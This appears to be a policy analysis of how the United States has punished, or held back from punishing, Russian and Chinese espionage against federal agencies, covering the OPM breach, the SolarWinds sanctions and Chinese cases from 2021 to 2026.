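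China told American diplomats that it had arrested some criminals over the breach, according to Firstpost's *Chinese national accused of providing malware for theft arrested by US authorities* (2017). Blaming criminals allowed the Chinese government to cooperate without admitting responsibility. The claim contradicts what American officials believed, unless the people arrested were contractors or scapegoats.

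The closest the United States came to a prosecution over the OPM breach was the case of Yu Pingan, a computer teacher from Shanghai. Federal agents arrested him at Los Angeles airport on 21 August 2017, when he arrived with a group of teachers to visit a university. Prosecutors accused him of supplying hackers with Sakula, a rare program for controlling other people's computers. Investigators and security researchers had also linked Sakula to the OPM breach, and many headlines connected Yu with it. But MeriTalk's *Chinese National Arrested for Supplying Malware Connected to OPM Breach* (2017) acknowledged that the criminal complaint did not mention OPM. NDTV (2017) reported that the only charge was conspiracy to commit computer hacking, over breaches of three American companies between 2012 and 2014.

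Yu pleaded guilty. In February 2019 a judge sentenced him to the 18 months he had already spent in custody and let him go home. He also had to pay nearly $1.1 million to five companies at $100 a month, which would take more than 900 years. Reuters' *Malware broker behind U.S. hacks is now teaching computer skills in China* reports that later that year he was back teaching at his old school, where one of his courses was on English for internet security.

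In the 2018 case against MSS officers in Jiangsu, the Justice Department alleged that an employee of a French aerospace manufacturer had installed Sakula on a company computer for one of the officers. Prosecutors have therefore twice brought charges over the use of Sakula against companies, but none over the OPM theft. This fits the official tolerance of espionage against governments, though it does not prove that prosecutors were acting on it. Several groups may have used Sakula, and the government may never have identified the people who entered OPM's network.

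Barr publicly blamed China for the theft on 10 February 2020. When he announced the Equifax charges, he listed "the theft of personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management" as an example of China's appetite for Americans' data (transcript, Rev 2020). He gave no evidence and announced no penalty for the theft. By then the accusation probably put few secrets at risk, and the Trump administration was already confronting China over trade and hacking.

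Nearly all the known consequences of the theft fell on the United States. OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, resigned in July 2015, and its chief information officer, Donna Seymour, followed in February 2016. The government ordered a 30-day effort to improve security, after which more than half of the largest agencies required strong authentication for almost all users with special access. OPM also signed a $20 million contract for credit monitoring and identity protection for the 4.2 million people in the first group. The Defense Department arranged three years of similar services for the 21.5 million in the second, and Congress then required ten years of protection and $5 million in insurance. These services protect people against fraud but can do little to stop Chinese intelligence from using records of their debts and foreign relatives.

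## The expulsions and sanctions that followed the SolarWinds intrusions

On 15 April 2021, less than six years after the OPM breach, the United States publicly punished a foreign intelligence service for spying on federal agencies. Russia's SVR had entered the networks of nine agencies and about 100 companies, many of them through software from SolarWinds, a Texas company. President Biden accused the SVR by name, expelled ten Russian officials, sanctioned six technology companies and restricted American lending to the Russian government. He announced these measures together with penalties for election interference and the occupation of Crimea, so it is hard to tell how much of the punishment was for the hacking.

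### The tampered update

SolarWinds sells Orion, a network monitoring and management program that the federal government used widely. The hackers were inside SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by Congress's auditors. SolarWinds could not establish exactly how they got in, but says in *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* that they probably guessed a password, deceived an employee or exploited an unknown flaw in another supplier's product. The hackers studied the company's systems and email for at least nine months before testing their method in October 2019.

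Programmers write software as source code, which an automated "build" system turns into a finished product. The hackers put a program called Sunspot into the build system, and it inserted malicious code called Sunburst into Orion during the build. They left Orion's stored source code unchanged, since a programmer might have noticed a change there. The versions of Orion that SolarWinds released between March and June 2020 contained Sunburst, and customers installed them as routine updates.

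Sunburst then tried to contact a server the hackers controlled, which let them see whom they had reached and choose their victims. They sent a "kill switch" to disable the malicious code at organisations they did not want, according to a Washington Post report in Anchorage Daily News' *Biden administration to sanction Russia for SolarWinds hacks* (2021). In the networks they chose, they copied email and files. In November 2020 the security company FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems, and it later warned SolarWinds about the tampered software, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response (infographic)*.

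### How many victims

Press reports often gave the number of customers who downloaded the update as the number the SVR hacked. The figures are very different.

| What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Customers that downloaded an affected version of Orion | Up to 18,000 |
| Computer systems the SVR could have spied on or disrupted | More than 16,000 |
| Customers the SVR hacked through the update | Fewer than 100 |
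| All known victims in the United States, by any route | Nine federal agencies and about 100 companies |

The first and third figures come from SolarWinds. Some customers never installed the update, and others installed it on servers with no internet access, where Sunburst could not contact the hackers. The second is the White House figure for potential access. Anne Neuberger, Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber, gave the last figure in February 2021 (Fox, 2021, *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*). Her figure is slightly higher than the company's estimate because it includes victims whom the SVR reached by other means (BNN Bloomberg, *SolarWinds Says Russian Group Likely Took Data During Cyber Attack*). The SVR also broke into an email security firm and a Microsoft partner to reach their customers, and it guessed passwords at two agencies.

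The nine agencies were the departments of State, Justice, Treasury, Energy, Commerce and Homeland Security, along with NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Institutes of Health. The Anchorage Daily News report says all the stolen data was unclassified. Even so, Neuberger thought the hackers probably had access to every email and file on the networks they entered.

### The package of 15 April

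The table matches the main penalties with the conduct that officials gave as the reason for each.

| Penalty | Conduct |
|---|---|
| Formal accusation of the SVR | SolarWinds |
| Sanctions on six technology companies | Hacking by Russia's intelligence services, including SolarWinds |
| Expulsion of ten officials from Russia's mission in Washington | SolarWinds and election interference |
| Limits on buying Russian government debt | SolarWinds and election interference |
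| Sanctions on 16 people and 16 organisations | Election interference and disinformation |
| Sanctions on five people and three organisations | The occupation of Crimea |

In January, the outgoing Trump administration had said only that the hackers were "likely" Russian. Some intelligence officials had wanted to say more, but White House staff feared angering Trump, who had publicly played down Russia's role. The Biden administration now said it had "high confidence" that the SVR was responsible. Britain made the same accusation that day, and Australia, Canada and the European Union supported it. American agencies also published the software flaws that the SVR was exploiting, so that organisations could fix them.

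The evidence linking the six companies to SolarWinds is thin, and the U.S. Treasury did not allege that any of them had worked on the operation. It did not have to, because Biden's new executive order allowed it to sanction a company simply for operating in Russia's technology sector. The Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russia with Sweeping New Sanctions Authority* (2021) ties four of the six to the SVR. Pasit and SVA, a state research institute, did research for the SVR's hacking operations, while Neobit and AST worked for the SVR and for Russia's two other main intelligence services, the FSB and the military's GRU. The other two were ERA Technopolis, a defence ministry technology park that housed GRU hackers, and Positive Technologies, a security company whose conventions the FSB and GRU used for recruiting.

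The SVR was not on the list. Positive Technologies probably had the most to lose, since it sold to foreign governments and international companies. In July the Commerce Department added the same six companies to its Entity List.

The expelled officials included intelligence officers. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021), an official was asked how the government had chosen them and said they had acted in a manner inconsistent with their status, the usual diplomatic phrase for spying. Nobody claimed that they had taken part in the hacking.

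The debt restrictions were the only measure aimed at the Russian economy as a whole. From 14 June, American financial institutions could no longer buy new bonds directly from Russia's central bank, finance ministry or national wealth fund, or lend them money. The ban included rouble bonds, which an earlier ban had left out. More than 80% of the Russian government's borrowing was in roubles, and foreigners held about a quarter of the roughly $185 billion rouble bond market. But Americans could still buy the same bonds from whoever bought them first. Officials hoped that the ban would frighten other investors and raise Russia's borrowing costs, and they warned that they could extend it.

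### Why the price of the hack is unknown

Officials on the press call linked the day's actions to both SolarWinds and election interference, without specifying which actions responded to which. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Russia* (2021), Biden also described the expulsions as a consequence of both. He had promised during the election campaign to respond to any interference, so Russia would probably have faced some expulsions and sanctions even if the SVR had never hacked SolarWinds.

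In *Sanctioning Russia for SolarWinds*, Chesney (2021) wrote that the debt restrictions did not appear to rest specifically on hacking. If so, the hack accounted for the accusation, some of the expulsions and sanctions on a few companies, but it accounted for much more if officials would not have restricted the debt without it. The public documents do not show which is the case. Ashdown (2021), writing for the defence publisher Janes, noted that the press had presented the measures as a response to SolarWinds, while official comments were broader.

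The administration had reasons to combine them. Andrea Kendall-Taylor, a Russia specialist at a Washington think tank, said in The Nation Thailand's *U.S. imposes economic sanctions on Russia over cyberspying* that a single package would let the administration stop reacting to Russia and get on with its own agenda. It also meant fewer confrontations with Vladimir Putin, to whom Biden had just proposed a summit. But a Russian official deciding whether to approve another operation like SolarWinds could not have worked out how much of the penalty was for SolarWinds. Officials also said that parts of the response would "remain unseen", and nothing public shows what those were or whether they hurt the SVR.

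### The case for punishing espionage

In January 2021, the agencies investigating the hack called it an intelligence-gathering effort in the *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021), published by CISA, which helps defend civilian federal networks. The new administration needed a different description to punish Russia without condemning American spying. By February, officials were calling the operation "indiscriminate" and potentially "disruptive", and Neuberger said a compromise of this size was more than a single incident of espionage.

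On the April press call, a reporter asked why the SolarWinds intrusions deserved a response when the United States and its allies also engage in cyber espionage. A senior official gave three reasons: the scale of the compromise, the speed with which a hacker can turn from spying to sabotage, and the cost to the victims, most of them private companies. The official did not say that breaking into federal agencies was wrong in itself.

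The argument from scale depends on counting access that the SVR never used. Some officials privately thought the operation was fairly discriminating, because the hackers had picked out for spying well under 1% of the organisations that downloaded the update, and had disabled their code elsewhere. A senior official replied that the broad access was itself destabilising, because the SVR could so quickly have used it for sabotage. Both descriptions are accurate, but "indiscriminate" describes how the SVR distributed its code much better than how it spied.

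The cost to companies is a better argument. Thousands of organisations could not tell at first whether the SVR had chosen them as targets, so they had to search their networks and sometimes rebuild them. The OPM breach was expensive too, but the government paid for most of the clean-up. Chesney accepted that high enough costs might in theory make spying unacceptable, but could not see how anyone would apply such a rule. Hackers cannot know in advance what their victims will spend on repairs.

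The hackers could also have used their access for sabotage. In 2017 the GRU spread NotPetya through tampered updates to a Ukrainian accounting program, destroying data at companies around the world. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, called SolarWinds "classic espionage" in Nextgov's *Key Senator Wants Biden to Raise SolarWinds in International Negotiations* (2021), but said nothing would have stopped the hackers from shutting down all 18,000 companies. This was an overstatement, because Sunburst could not contact the hackers from every customer's network, but the hackers could still have done enormous damage.

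Chesney objected that the SVR did not have the GRU's record of destruction. The administration treated the Russian government as a single actor, which is reasonable if Putin can order either service to attack. Chris Painter, formerly the State Department's top cyber official, raised the more basic problem that most intrusions can be used for destructive ends. The argument would therefore also cover much American spying.

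### A rule nobody could state

Chesney went through the factors in the Treasury's statement and found none that could have been sufficient on its own. For example, the United States does not consider government networks or banks off limits to its own spies. He thought officials might have acted without agreeing on which line Russia had crossed, and suspected that months of headlines had created pressure to respond.

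A ban on tampering with software updates was the most promising candidate for a rule. It would be fairly easy to state and would protect everyone. Canada's government warned that the operation might have undermined public confidence in downloading updates, which people need to fix security flaws. Chesney wondered whether the ban would cover all software or only programs like Orion. A harder problem is that American agencies would have to obey it too, and the administration did not offer to do so.

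Kristen Eichensehr, a law professor, was more sympathetic. She had already urged the government to break its usual silence when spying risked turning into disruption. In Just Security's *SolarWinds*, she argued that officials had offered several factors that together distinguished the operation from the OPM breach. But she wanted them to explain which factors were essential, because other governments were supposed to learn from the response. A year later, in *Not Illegal* (Eichensehr 2022), she concluded that the operation probably did not violate international law, and noted that the United States had never said it did.

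Others saw the sanctions as hypocritical. Some officials had advised the administration not to base sanctions specifically on SolarWinds because this would invite criticism of American spying, according to *In Punishing Russia for SolarWinds, Biden Upends US Convention on Cyber Espionage*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by the American Security Council Foundation. Thomas Rid, an expert on Russian hacking, asked how the operation differed from the best work of the United States and its closest intelligence allies. Jim Langevin, a Democratic congressman who generally supported the package, said SolarWinds had "all the trappings of traditional espionage" and asked Biden to explain the new policy. In the Quincy Institute's *Biden Sanctions Russia for Cyber Espionage*, the Russia specialist Anatol Lieven said no country had previously imposed sanctions over espionage, because every country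 spies.

Painter gave the most persuasive answer to the charge of hypocrisy. Although he rejected the administration's reasoning, he thought the United States was entitled to show its displeasure at being spied on, without claiming to enforce a global rule. Governments have expelled each other's spies on that basis for generations. This is a good defence of the expulsions but is less useful for deterrence, because the SVR would have to guess how much spying the United States would tolerate.

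### Too little, or beside the point

Members of both parties praised the package and urged Biden to go further. Bruce Schneier, in *Biden Administration Imposes Sanctions on Russia for SolarWinds*, wrote that the response felt like too little, though he left the question of deterrence to people with experience in foreign relations. The law firm Mayer Brown (2021) called the measures a "modest expansion" of existing sanctions. Biden said he could have gone further but had chosen to be proportionate.

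Several experts had doubted beforehand that any penalty would work. Paul Kolbe, who once ran the CIA's Russian operations, said he struggled to think of a single case in which sanctions had changed Russia's behaviour. Borghard (2021), in *Punitive Response to SolarWinds Would Be Misplaced, But Cyber Deterrence Still Matters*, agreed that retaliation over SolarWinds was unlikely to alter the Russian government's calculation. The intelligence was valuable, and the finance ministry would bear the somewhat higher borrowing costs. The administration was also improving its defences. Officials on the press call described a rapid effort to introduce encryption, stronger logins and better monitoring at the nine agencies, and in May an order set security standards for software that the government buys.

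### Moscow's reply

Russia denied any part in the hacking and retaliated the next day. It expelled ten American diplomats, as many as the United States had expelled, and barred eight current and former officials from entering the country, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Some White House Officials Reportedly Asked Biden Not to Tie New Sanctions* (2021). It also promised to restrict the American embassy's travel and local hiring. The hiring restrictions did more damage than the expulsions. Within weeks, the embassy announced that it would cut its consular workforce by three-quarters and stop most visa services.

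### What the SVR did next

The penalties did not stop the SVR. On 27 May 2021, six weeks after the announcement, Microsoft reported that the same group had taken over an account that the US Agency for International Development used for mass emails, and had sent malicious links to about 3,000 addresses at more than 150 organisations, many of them involved in aid or human rights. The Justice Department seized two web domains the hackers were using. Biden met Putin in Geneva as planned on 16 June and gave him a list of 16 types of critical infrastructure that he said should be off limits to attack, but the list did not restrict ordinary spying.

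In October 2021 Microsoft described another SVR campaign, which had begun in May. The hackers were attacking companies that sell and manage cloud services, hoping to use those companies' access to reach their customers. Microsoft had warned more than 140 such companies and believed that as many as 14 had been broken into. Between July and mid-October it had also told 609 customers about nearly 23,000 attempted attacks by the group, very few of which had succeeded. An American official dismissed the activity as unsophisticated and routine. In April, officials had threatened "substantial and lasting costs" if malicious hacking continued, but the administration announced no new sanctions over either campaign.

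The SVR may have become more cautious about tampering with software updates. In December 2023, American, British and Polish agencies warned that it had been breaking into servers running TeamCity, a program that developers use to build and test software. This access could have let it tamper with updates again, but the agencies had not seen it do so. Fear of another American response is one possible reason, though this is hard to confirm because a deterred operation never takes place. The SVR may also not have found a suitable supplier yet, or companies may have been watching for the method by then.

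The SVR's next major theft was from Microsoft. In late November 2023 its hackers guessed the password to an old test account, which had no second login check, and used the account's permissions to reach the company's email. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024 and disclosed it a week later. The hackers had copied emails and attachments from senior executives and from staff in the security and legal teams, at first looking for what Microsoft knew about them. By March they had used passwords and other secrets from those emails to access some of Microsoft's source code and internal systems.

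The stolen messages included emails with federal agencies, some of which contained login details. In April 2024 CISA ordered the affected agencies to examine the stolen emails and replace any exposed passwords and keys. In the months after the disclosure, the United States announced no expulsions, sanctions or criminal charges over the theft, even though the victim was one of the largest American companies.

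This was a much weaker case for punishment by the factors that officials had listed in 2021. The SVR had entered one company's email with a guessed password, without corrupting an update or forcing thousands of organisations to check their networks. The United States also had fewer penalties left to threaten, and adding a few more names to the Treasury's sanctions list would have made little difference to Moscow. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies had frozen hundreds of billions of dollars in Russian reserves and expelled hundreds of Russian officials, and Washington had used Biden's April 2021 order for much of its sanctions campaign.

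## Responses to Chinese espionage since 2021

The United States has punished China less heavily for spying on federal agencies than it punished Russia in April 2021. Since then it has blamed Chinese hackers for breaking into the State, Commerce, Treasury, Justice and Energy departments, among others, but it has mostly penalised private companies and individuals that hack for the Chinese state.

| Case | Victims | What the hackers took | First formal accusation against China | Penalty |
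|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange servers, 2021 | Tens of thousands of computers and networks, mostly private | Access to email | July 2021, over four months after Microsoft disclosed the hacks | None at the time; charges against two contractors, made public in 2025 |
| State and Commerce email, 2023 | 22 organisations, including both departments | Officials' emails, about 60,000 of them from the State Department | Spring 2024, over nine months after discovery | None announced |
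| Salt Typhoon, disclosed in 2024 | At least nine telecommunications companies | Call records, messages and audio | October 2024, about a month after the first press reports | Sanctions on one contractor |
| Treasury Department, 2024 | The department's central offices | Unclassified documents | December 2024, within weeks | Sanctions on one hacker, and later charges |
| QScan and QTRouter, 2018 to 2026 | NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate and others | Data for sale to Chinese agencies | August 2026, seven years after an attack on NASA | Seizure of web domains |
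| CIA, FBI and Agriculture Department systems, 2026 | Several agencies | Unclear | None by 6 December 2026 | None |

### The Exchange hacks and the APT40 charges

Exchange is Microsoft's email and calendar software, which many organisations run on their own servers. In late February and early March 2021, hackers used four flaws in it to break into servers around the world. Microsoft blamed China in March, but the US government did not do so until 19 July. According to KTVZ's *US blames China for hacks, opening new front in cyber offensive*, an official said the government had wanted to be highly confident, and to publish technical details with the accusation that would help other companies.

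The Biden administration blamed the campaign on hackers affiliated with the MSS (White House, *The United States, Joined by Allies and Partners, Attributes Malicious Cyber Activity*, 2021). It called the campaign espionage but, as after SolarWinds, stressed the clean-up costs for private victims. It also accused the MSS of employing contractors who ran ransomware and extortion schemes for their own profit. The European Union, Britain and NATO criticised China too, although the Carnegie Endowment (2021) found the American statement the most specific and direct.

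The administration announced criminal charges the same day, but over different hacking. According to the Justice Department's *Four Chinese Nationals Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged*, a San Diego grand jury had indicted three officers from the MSS branch in Hainan province and a hacker, Wu Shurong, who worked for their front company. Security companies call the group APT40. Between 2011 and 2018 it allegedly broke into companies, universities and government bodies in a dozen countries and took technology for submersibles and self-driving vehicles, research on Ebola, and information that could help Chinese state companies win foreign railway contracts. Staff at a Hainan university helped run the front company's payroll.

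Prosecutors said much of this theft was meant to benefit Chinese companies, and one of the two counts was conspiracy to commit economic espionage, so the charges fitted the old American rule against commercial theft. The United States did not penalise the Exchange hacks themselves, which the White House had described as espionage, until prosecutors charged Xu Zewei and his co-defendant years later.

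In AJOT's *Biden team has no immediate plan to sanction China over hacks*, a Bloomberg report, Biden administration officials said they had not imposed sanctions because the Chinese officials they could target probably had no dollar assets and no plans to visit the United States. They also thought sanctions would work best if a coalition imposed them. Biden's own reason, reported in the Washington Examiner's *US blames China for Microsoft hack and other cyber schemes*, was that he understood the Chinese government to be protecting the hackers, and perhaps accommodating them, but not doing the hacking itself.

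None of these reasons is very convincing. The SVR's officers presumably had few dollar assets either, and the Treasury had sanctioned Russian technology companies instead. Allies had supported the accusation over SolarWinds without joining the American sanctions. Biden's explanation was hard to reconcile with the indictment, which named three serving MSS officers.

The Washington Examiner's *Biden's response to China hack seen as tepid* (2021) gave a simpler explanation, that American economic ties with China made the administration cautious. A month later an American official again blamed a lack of "consensus" among allies, the Washington Examiner reported. Economic ties may also explain that lack of consensus, since European economies depended heavily on trade with China too.

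### The theft of State and Commerce email

In May and June 2023, Chinese hackers read the email of the American officials who dealt most closely with China. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts that investigated major breaches. The board found that the hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, which let them forge the tokens that show a user has logged in. Because of a second flaw, the forged tokens worked on almost any Exchange Online account. When the board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key.

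The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Ambassador to China Nicholas Burns, and the State Department's senior official for East Asia. The hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 June because it had paid Microsoft extra for detailed logs and written its own alert for unusual activity.

Secretary of State Antony Blinken left for Beijing the day after the discovery, on a visit that American officials hoped would repair relations. Raimondo was also preparing to visit China. Officials told CNN (2023) that the emails had probably given China insight into American thinking before Blinken's trip, although the hackers had reached only an unclassified system.

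Blinken raised the hack with Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, in Jakarta on 13 July. He promised "appropriate action" but refused to discuss it. An American official did not go as far as saying that Blinken had directly accused China, according to an AFP report in SpaceWar. On 12 July, a State Department spokesman said, "We have not yet made a public attribution" (SpaceWar).

The Cyber Safety Review Board blamed the intrusion on a group associated with the Chinese government, but directed its criticism and most of its recommendations at Microsoft and other cloud companies. It called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. The US government announced no sanctions, charges or expulsions over the theft.

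This is the closest recent parallel to the OPM breach. The hackers took government information that had obvious intelligence value but little commercial value, at a time when the administration wanted better relations with China. The main difference is that this time a government panel eventually published a detailed account naming China. Better security at Microsoft could do more to prevent a repeat than sanctions on a few Chinese officers, so the panel's emphasis on security was sensible even if diplomacy also encouraged it.

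### The Treasury breach and Salt Typhoon

The government began punishing Chinese political espionage more openly in March 2024, when the Justice Department charged seven alleged members of APT31. The group had spent about 14 years hacking politicians, American businesses and critics of China. The Treasury sanctioned two of the defendants and the company in Wuhan that employed them. Prosecutors said the group had both economic and foreign intelligence aims.

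In December 2024, the Treasury told Congress that Chinese state hackers had accessed some of its employees' computers and unclassified documents. On 17 January 2025, it sanctioned Yin Kecheng, a Shanghai hacker whom it linked to the MSS. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025) cites the clause on unauthorised access to government computers, which Biden had added to the sanctions order the day before the sanctions.

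The same announcement covered Salt Typhoon, a much larger campaign. Its hackers had entered at least nine American telecommunications companies and taken call records, unencrypted messages and audio from selected people, including government officials, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Sanctions Chinese Hackers for Treasury, Telecom Breaches*. They had also reached the systems that phone companies use to handle wiretap requests (Nextgov's *US sanctions Chinese firm behind sweeping Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025)). Those systems could show Chinese intelligence which of its own agents the United States was watching.

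Salt Typhoon was intelligence espionage by the American definition, although its victims were phone companies. China's spies wanted to know what politicians and officials were saying and had little interest in the companies' business secrets. American agencies do the same kind of work abroad, as their spying on Huawei shows.

The Treasury nevertheless sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe, a Chinese security company that it said was directly involved, under the order's clause on harm to critical infrastructure. That was a broad reading of the clause, because intercepting a call does not stop the phone from working. But it meant the Treasury did not have to show a "significant threat", as the access clause would have required. The Treasury called the campaign a dramatic escalation and mentioned the high cost of repairs, much as officials had done after SolarWinds.

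Treasury's announcement was the first to formally link the Salt Typhoon campaign to a particular company and to the MSS. CyberScoop's *Treasury sanctions Chinese cybersecurity company, affiliate for Salt Typhoon hacks* called it the first formal attribution for the campaign, but the FBI and CISA had already blamed hackers affiliated with China the previous October.

### Hackers who sell to the state

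Donald Trump's second administration at first continued this policy. On 5 March 2025, it announced charges against 12 Chinese citizens. Prosecutors in New York charged eight employees of i-Soon, a private hacking company, and two officers of the Ministry of Public Security (MPS), China's police ministry. The other two defendants were Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, alleged members of the hacking group APT27.

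The announcement, which the Maryland security centre MCAC republished, lists American critics of China, a large religious organisation, several Asian foreign ministries, and American federal and state agencies, including the Treasury, among the victims. Some of the hackers followed orders from the MPS or the MSS, and others stole data on their own initiative and sold it to the Chinese ministries. i-Soon allegedly charged between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. American officials told the Associated Press that using private firms gave cover to Chinese state security (The Korea Times' *US charges Chinese hackers, government officials in broad cybercrime campaign* (2025)).

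The Treasury sanctioned Zhou and his company, Shanghai Heiying, the same day. The Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions China-based Hacker* described him as a data broker who had sold stolen data and access to hacked networks since at least 2018. In 2020 he seemed to be working from a list of what his customers wanted, including border-crossing records and data on public servants. The Treasury thought the list almost certainly came from Chinese intelligence. The State Department offered up to $2 million for information leading to the arrest or conviction of Zhou or Yin.

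Espionage is easier to prosecute when hackers are paid for each email inbox they break into. Unlike a salaried intelligence officer, who serves the state, a broker who steals first and looks for a buyer afterwards is also an ordinary thief, so prosecutors can condemn the theft without saying that governments should not spy on each other. Some officials still went further. According to the Justice Department, Sue Bai, who was running its National Security Division, promised to pursue those who threaten security "by stealing from our government and our people". In 2015, officials had avoided saying anything like that about the hack of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM).

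### How trade talks stop penalties

On 30 October 2025, Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in South Korea. The United States dropped a plan for 100% tariffs on Chinese goods, and China postponed a licensing system for exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Five weeks later, the Financial Times reported that the administration had halted plans to sanction the MSS over Salt Typhoon to avoid endangering the truce (NDTV's *US Halted Plans To Sanction Chinese Spy Agency To Maintain Trade Truce* (2025)). The newspaper also reported that the administration would not introduce major new export controls on China.

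Reuters could not immediately confirm the report, and the Treasury declined to comment. But a later Reuters investigation, published in The Standard, found that the administration had shelved other measures before a summit planned for April 2026: a ban on China Telecom's American operations, limits on Chinese equipment in data centres and a proposed ban on routers made by TP-Link. Managers at the Commerce Department told the staff who handled foreign technology threats to "focus on Iran and Russia".

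China can deter American sanctions without openly threatening to retaliate. Sanctions on China's Ministry of State Security would be mainly symbolic, because it probably has very little property in the United States. China could respond by cutting off rare earths, which would quickly hurt American manufacturers. Officials can foresee this, so they favour a trade deal with large, immediate benefits over a penalty whose benefit is small and uncertain. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, told Reuters that China had shown it was willing to use this leverage, and that this "ties the president's hands".

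A delay can also last much longer than intended, because after each meeting officials have another one to protect. Trump had already invited Xi to visit the United States later in 2026. Matt Pearl, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said it would be unfortunate if the pause was more than "a short-term, tactical decision" (Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda*). A year later, the administration does not appear to have revived the sanctions.

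Pearl pointed out that earlier administrations had also toned down their criticism of China during economic negotiations. Obama held back his sanctions before Xi's visit in 2015, and Steven Mnuchin reportedly blocked sanctions meant to accompany the APT10 charges in 2018. In 2015, however, the United States got a promise about commercial theft in return for withholding sanctions over it, while the reported terms of the 2025 truce did not require China to limit its hacking.

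Trade talks have not stopped every penalty. Italy extradited Xu Zewei to the United States in April 2026, weeks before Trump and Xi met, and the trade truce survived. In September the Treasury sanctioned Xinbi Guarantee, an online marketplace for Chinese-speaking criminals (Treasury Department, *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations*). In October the government sanctioned a Chinese start-up and four entities belonging to an investment firm over an engineer's theft of Google's AI trade secrets, as China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports.

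China had less reason to retaliate for any of these measures than for sanctions on one of its ministries. The White House also did not fully control some of the decisions, because prosecutors decide on charges independently and the State Department said the law required the October sanctions. A trade truce is most likely to block a penalty that is severe, aimed directly at the Chinese state and entirely up to the president.

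### The hacking platforms of August 2026

On 26 August 2026, the Justice Department and the FBI announced that they had seized web domains belonging to two Chinese hacking platforms. The Justice Department (2026) said that a state-sponsored group employed by a private company, Nanjing Xinjiuwei, had built and run both platforms. It said the group's victims included NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate, the National Institutes of Health and the departments of Energy, Justice, and Health and Human Services.

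The first platform, QScan, searched the internet for vulnerable devices, such as home routers and security cameras, and infected them. The second, QTRouter, sent hackers' traffic through the infected devices so that an attack seemed to come from another country or from the victim's own area. Both platforms needed the seized domains to communicate and check users' credentials, so the seizure disabled them (The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve*).

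The company's clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army, according to KSL's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate*. An FBI official said the company sold them stolen data as well as hacking services. But neither the Justice Department nor the press reports described what the hackers took from each agency.

Investigators had been following the group's infrastructure since 2018, and one of the first attacks they examined was on NASA in 2019. Waiting so long may have helped them understand the network, but it also left the hackers free to attack the Senate in 2026. The department has not explained the delay.

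Attorney General Todd Blanche said that state-sponsored hackers would be "stopped and prosecuted", but the Justice Department announced only seizures that day. Neither charges nor sanctions against Nanjing Xinjiuwei appear to have followed by early December, though they still might, as sanctions did in an earlier case. In September 2024 the government disrupted Flax Typhoon's network of more than 200,000 hijacked devices. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China* linked the network to Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing company that the Treasury did not sanction until January 2025.

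A domain seizure works mainly by denying hackers the use of the domain, though the lost time and money are also a kind of penalty. Prosecutors need only a judge's approval, and no Chinese official loses money or the freedom to travel, so a seizure is probably easier to use during a trade truce than sanctions on a ministry. However, the hackers can register new domains and rebuild their tools.

### The CIA and FBI breaches

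In November 2026, the New York Times reported that the CIA and other spy agencies had found a breach in an intelligence system, with early signs of a link to China. On 4 December it reported that officials were "quite confident" of the link (Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026)). Analysts used the unclassified system to study publicly available information. Some officials and outside experts thought hackers linked to China had probably also broken into the Agriculture Department and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police use to check for wanted people and stolen property.

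The hackers had used Artex, which a Chinese engineer released in the summer as a defensive tool. It uses AI agents to automate steps that once needed a person, and others soon adapted it for attacks (Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). Officials thought it had let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession. The developer withdrew the code in October, but copies were still circulating. Because anyone can copy the tool, its use is weak evidence of who carried out an attack, and a formal accusation would need other evidence.

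By 6 December the government had not formally accused China, and no charges or sanctions had followed. The officials who spoke to the Times were anonymous. When Reuters asked for comment, CISA declined and the White House and FBI did not immediately respond, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The OPM case began the same way, but it is too early to conclude that this one will end as that one did. The government took over four months to blame China for the Exchange hacks, and nobody had yet said publicly how serious the 2026 breaches were.

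### Whether the old restraint has eroded

American officials have become much more willing to blame China for spying on government agencies. In 2015 they were under orders not to name China as responsible for the OPM breach, but in 2026 the Justice Department published a list of hacked agencies and named the contractor responsible. Officials under both Biden and Trump also used the new access clause within weeks of its creation.

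The penalties themselves have grown much less. The Trump administration charged Yin, whom the Treasury had already sanctioned over the breach of its own network. Axios therefore overstated the case in December 2025 when it wrote that the administration had not publicly responded to any of the past year's Chinese attacks on agencies. Yin is the only person in these cases whom the Treasury sanctioned specifically for breaking into a federal agency. The other penalties were for cases that also involved other harms, such as stolen business secrets, the harassment of dissidents or a threat to the phone network.

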